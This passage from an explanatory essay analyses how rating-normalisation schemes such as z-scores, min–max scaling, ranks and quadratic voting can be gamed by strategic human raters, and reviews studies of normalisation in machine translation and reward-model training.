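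By comparison, an honest rater whose 100 scores are spread evenly over the scale gives their favourite a z-score of 1.71. The campaigner therefore has almost six times as much influence on their favourite's average. They can get this influence without endpoint scores, because 99 scores of 4 stars and a single 5 produce the same z-scores as 99 zeros and a single 1. Clipping the raw scores wouldn't prevent this. An honest rater who found 99 answers equally good and one slightly better would have the same effect by accident.

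A user who can choose how many answers to rate can also increase their influence by giving identical scores to answers they don't care about. Rating 100 answers instead of 10 raises the favourite's maximum standardised score from 3 to about 10.

The same applies to a feature that many answers share, such as bullet points. If a share s of the answers have the feature and the rater gives those answers 1 and the others 0, each answer with the feature gets a z-score of √((1 − s) / s). This z-score is 1 if half the answers have the feature, 3 if a tenth do and about 10 if a hundredth do. Z-scores therefore give a campaigner the most influence over rare features.

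Even a rater with no special cause can have more at stake in some answers than in others. When the developers keep only the winning answer, the rater has most at stake in the answers most likely to win. Suppose A and B are the main contenders among ten answers. If the rater's honest scores are evenly spaced, with A first and B second, the z-scores of A and B differ by 0.35. The rater can widen that gap to 4.47 by giving A 1, B 0 and the other eight 0.5.

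The same weakness explains why limiting the sum of squares of each rater's weights didn't prevent the worst case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bullet points could determine which answer won, and the eleventh rater's gain depended on the winner.

Two campaigners can do better by supporting each other's favourites. Suppose they rate the same 100 answers and have different favourites. If each gives 1 to their own favourite and 0 to the rest, each favourite gets a z-score of 9.95 from one campaigner and −0.10 from the other, a total of 9.85. If each gives 1 to both favourites and 0 to the rest, each favourite gets 7 from both campaigners, a total of 14. Each would then be tempted to drop the other's favourite, so the deal depends on trust or a way to check the scores.

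### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting deliberately limits the sum of squared votes. Each voter receives a budget of, say, 100 credits, and the number of credits used on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast on it. One vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. A voter with stakes of 3 and 4 in two issues does best by casting 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Like the argument about ratings, this assumes that each extra vote on an issue is worth the same to the voter.

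Someone who cares about a single issue can cast ten votes on it, while someone who cares equally about 100 issues casts one vote on each. This ten-to-one ratio arises for the same reason as the campaigner's z-score of 10, but here it is intended, because the system is meant to reveal how much each issue matters to each voter. On a form that asks how good an answer is, the organisers would rather keep the rater's stake in the answer out of the scores.

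A quadratic voter also has a fixed number of credits, so adding issues they don't care about gains them nothing, whereas the budget under z-scores grows with the number of answers rated. A quadratic voter who is nearly indifferent can leave credits unspent, but under z-scores every rater has to spend the full budget. Someone who scores two answers 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same z-scores, −1 and 1, as someone who scores them 0 and 1.

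A designer could avoid this by limiting the sum of squares of each rater's scores and rescaling only the sets of scores that exceed the limit, so that mild opinions stay mild. But raters who wanted more influence would keep the honest proportions between their scores and enlarge them all until they reached the limit, and sincere raters with mild opinions would lose influence to them.

Voters can also gain by coordinating under quadratic voting. Suppose two voters each have 100 credits, and each cares about a different issue. If they act separately, each casts 10 votes on their own issue. If both spend 50 credits on each issue, each issue receives about 14 votes.

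People can also set dials under a limit on squares, though the result is no longer an average. Suppose the five people choosing an answer length start from their honest mean of 0.25, and each may nudge the setting by up to 0.01 a month. Three push down and two push up, so the setting falls by 0.01 a month until it reaches 0.15, the median. If there are several dials and the sum of the squares of each person's nudges is capped, each person's best nudge points directly toward their ideal point, assuming they want to minimize squared distance from it and think only one month ahead. Everyone then has equal pull, as they do under the geometric median, and the settings end up near it.

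### Stretching and ranking

Min–max scaling stretches each rater's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

stretched score = (score − the rater's lowest) / (the rater's highest − the rater's lowest)

Stretching each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 helps raters who use only part of the scale, but they still gain by exaggerating the scores between their lowest and highest. Five honest scores from 0.3 to 0.7 become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which give the rater a sum of 0.25. Reporting 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 raises the sum to 0.30. A campaigner gains less than under z-scores, because nobody's favourite can count for more than 1.

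One unusual answer can distort an honest rater's scores when they are stretched to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If the rater also sees a gibberish answer and gives it 1 out of 10, the same three answers become 0.75, 0.875 and 1, and the gap between the best two shrinks from 0.5 to 0.125.

A rank transform keeps only the order of each rater's scores. With m answers, the lowest becomes 0, the next 1/(m − 1), and so on up to 1, with tied answers sharing the average of their places. Apart from ties, every rater assigns the same set of numbers, choosing only which answer gets which. The sum of stake × score is largest when the scores are in the same order as the stakes, so honest ranking is best if every answer matters equally. Exaggerating a gap without changing the order has no effect, because 0.9 and 0.1 are treated the same as 0.6 and 0.5.

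But a rater who cares about one contest can still misreport the order. Suppose they think X is the best of ten answers and Y the second best, and they want X to beat Y. An honest ranking puts X ahead of Y by 1/9. Ranking Y last raises the gap to 1, enough to cancel out nine honest raters who put Y one place above X. Standard fitting to pairwise comparisons has the same weakness, since it amounts to a Borda count.

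Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used a version of ranking to train a reward model. Raters gave scores from 1 to 5 to about 114,000 critiques of edited images, all written by AI models, for logicality, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers replaced each score by its percentile among that rater's own scores:

percentile = share of the rater's scores that are lower + half the share that are equal

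If a rater gives 5 to 10% of the critiques and 4 to the next 30%, a 5 becomes 0.95 and a 4 becomes 0.75. If the same rater instead gives 5 to that whole 40%, each 5 becomes 0.80, because a 5 is worth less the more often the rater gives it.

Chen and colleagues then averaged the percentiles of four raters and converted the average into the matching value of a normal distribution, so that 0.5 became 0 and 0.95 became 1.64. This conversion gives a single rater more influence when the average is near 0 or 1. Suppose all four raters put a critique at 0.5, and one of them then lowers their percentile by 0.4. The final value falls by 0.25. If all four had started at 0.95, the same change would lower the final value by 0.61.

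The table compares the procedures for 100 answers. The honest rater's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the campaigner cares about only one answer.

| Procedure | Best scores if every answer matters alike | Honest rater's favourite counts as | Campaigner's favourite counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Endpoints | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean | Endpoints | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Z-scores | Honest scores, or the same scores evenly spread out | 1.71 | 9.95 |
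| Min–max scaling | Endpoints | 1 | 1 |
| Ranks | Any scores in the honest order | 1 | 1 |

### What honest raters lose

Suppose one rater sees three good answers and gives them 7, 8 and 9, while another sees three bad ones and gives them 1, 2 and 3. Z-scores turn both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and min–max scaling and ranks turn both into 0, 0.5 and 1. The best bad answer now scores higher than the worst good one, because these methods remove the difference between the answers as if it were a difference between the raters.

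Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, argues that when two raters of machine translations score different sentences and one gives higher scores, the scores alone can't show whether that rater is more lenient or saw better translations. In her example, a translation scored 50 gets a z-score of 0 if the rater's other scores are 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100.

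Rescaling adds random error when a rater has given few scores. A rater's mean over 19 scores, roughly the number of reports per rater in Nvidia's 2025 dataset, is typically off by 0.23 standard deviations, and the estimated spread is off by about a sixth. If a rater gives only two scores and they differ, the z-scores are always −1 and 1, so only their order is kept. A rater who gives every answer the same score has a spread of zero, so their z-scores are undefined. The organisers of the translation rankings that Knowles studied drop such raters, even though some may honestly have seen no difference.

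Z-scores also assume that each rater has one level of leniency and one spread. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) lists this among the simplifying assumptions researchers commonly make when interpreting differences between raters. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) gives a case where the assumption fails, using people's scores for recordings of an AI agent at work. Differences between fortnightly batches, which include everything that changed in the agent, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Taking account of who did the scoring raised this to 16.2%.

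However, the raters' severity depended on the question. They differed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether the video froze. A single adjustment per rater would therefore have corrected some questions too much and others too little. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's labels also shift with their state while they work, which one mean and one spread can't capture either.

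### Measured effects

Most of the evidence on normalisation comes from machine translation, where people score the output of competing systems. Even trained professionals differ in severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gave raters about the same amount of work, with the same number of passages from each system, but their average scores varied by up to 20% around the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

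Knowles reanalysed the 2018 to 2020 rankings from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that ranks systems by average z-score. She removed one system at a time, recalculated the z-scores and checked whether the remaining systems kept their order. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, the order should not have changed.

| System removed | Order changed: sentences shown singly | Order changed: sentences shown within documents |
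|---|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked | 4 of 21 language pairs | 18 of 25 |
| The highest-ranked | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

When raters saw single sentences, nearly every batch included translations from every system. When they saw whole documents, a batch had room for only some of the systems, so a system's z-scores depended on which other systems happened to be in the same batches. Many of the changes in ranking were small swaps between systems of similar quality.

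In the 2020 English to German data, Knowles left two systems' raw scores unchanged and lowered the scores of the human translations rated alongside them. When she divided those scores by 1.5, the first system ranked significantly above the second. Dividing them by 2 reversed the order, again significantly.

Knowles suggests having all raters score a common calibration set and estimating each rater's mean and spread from those scores. That would separate harsh raters from hard material. But a strategic rater who recognised the calibration items could give them scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 around a mean of 0.5. Every later score of 1 would then count as a z-score of 10, no matter how many the rater gave. To prevent this, the calibration items would have to look like all the others.

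Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested whether normalisation makes rankings easier to repeat. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, three for each passage, and simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets. They measured the chance that a second study would reproduce the direction of every significant difference in the first.

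Z-scores gave the most repeatable rankings when the same rater scored all the systems' translations of a document and raters had equal workloads, but the gain was sometimes small. The gain was much larger when some raters did far more work than others, or when the researchers assigned translations without grouping them. Rescaling each rater's scores to a common mean, without equalising the spread, helped somewhat less with ungrouped translations.

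Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly", because the largest gains came in studies that did not follow their other advice. For English to German, grouping alone roughly doubled the chance of a repeatable ranking. They also warn that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. Knowles's results are a reason to take this warning seriously, since z-scores may reliably reproduce the effects of an unbalanced assignment.

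Recent work on AI judges and reward models has found small effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether correcting for how severely AI models mark essays would change which models agreed best with human markers. Several models next to each other in the ranking swapped places, but randomly shuffled corrections produced larger changes. Chen and colleagues describe their percentile method as "slightly superior" to raw averages and z-scores at predicting a left-out rater's scores, but give no figures for the difference.

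Before normalising, Chen and colleagues also excluded one of their five raters, who had given high scores to nearly everything. Z-scores would have magnified that rater's few low scores. If 1% of someone's scores are 4 and the rest are 5, each 4 becomes a z-score of about −10.

Developers also normalise the outputs of several reward models before combining them. *DARC* (2026) converts each model's scores for the candidate answers to a question into z-scores, so that a model with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate. Reward models have no stake in the result, but the arithmetic is the same. When the candidates are almost equally good, dividing by the tiny spread in scores magnifies trivial differences, so a candidate that a model scores slightly above 16 others can get a z-score of 4.

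These studies measured how well normalisation handles differences in raters' severity, and the benefits were modest when the work was already well balanced. None of them tested raters who were trying to influence the result.

Organisers can also try to get raters to use the scale the same way from the start. *Z-Reward* (2026), a method for scoring AI-generated images, gave raters 15 to 20 example images for each score level, so that they could score a new image by finding the most similar examples. The researchers audited the raters and used training data only from those whose accuracy passed a threshold. The examples reduce honest differences in how raters use the scale, while preserving the gap between a rater who saw good images and one who saw bad ones. They don't change the incentive to exaggerate, since a score of 5 still pulls the average up more than a 4, but with the audits, a rater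 who exaggerates risks having their data excluded.
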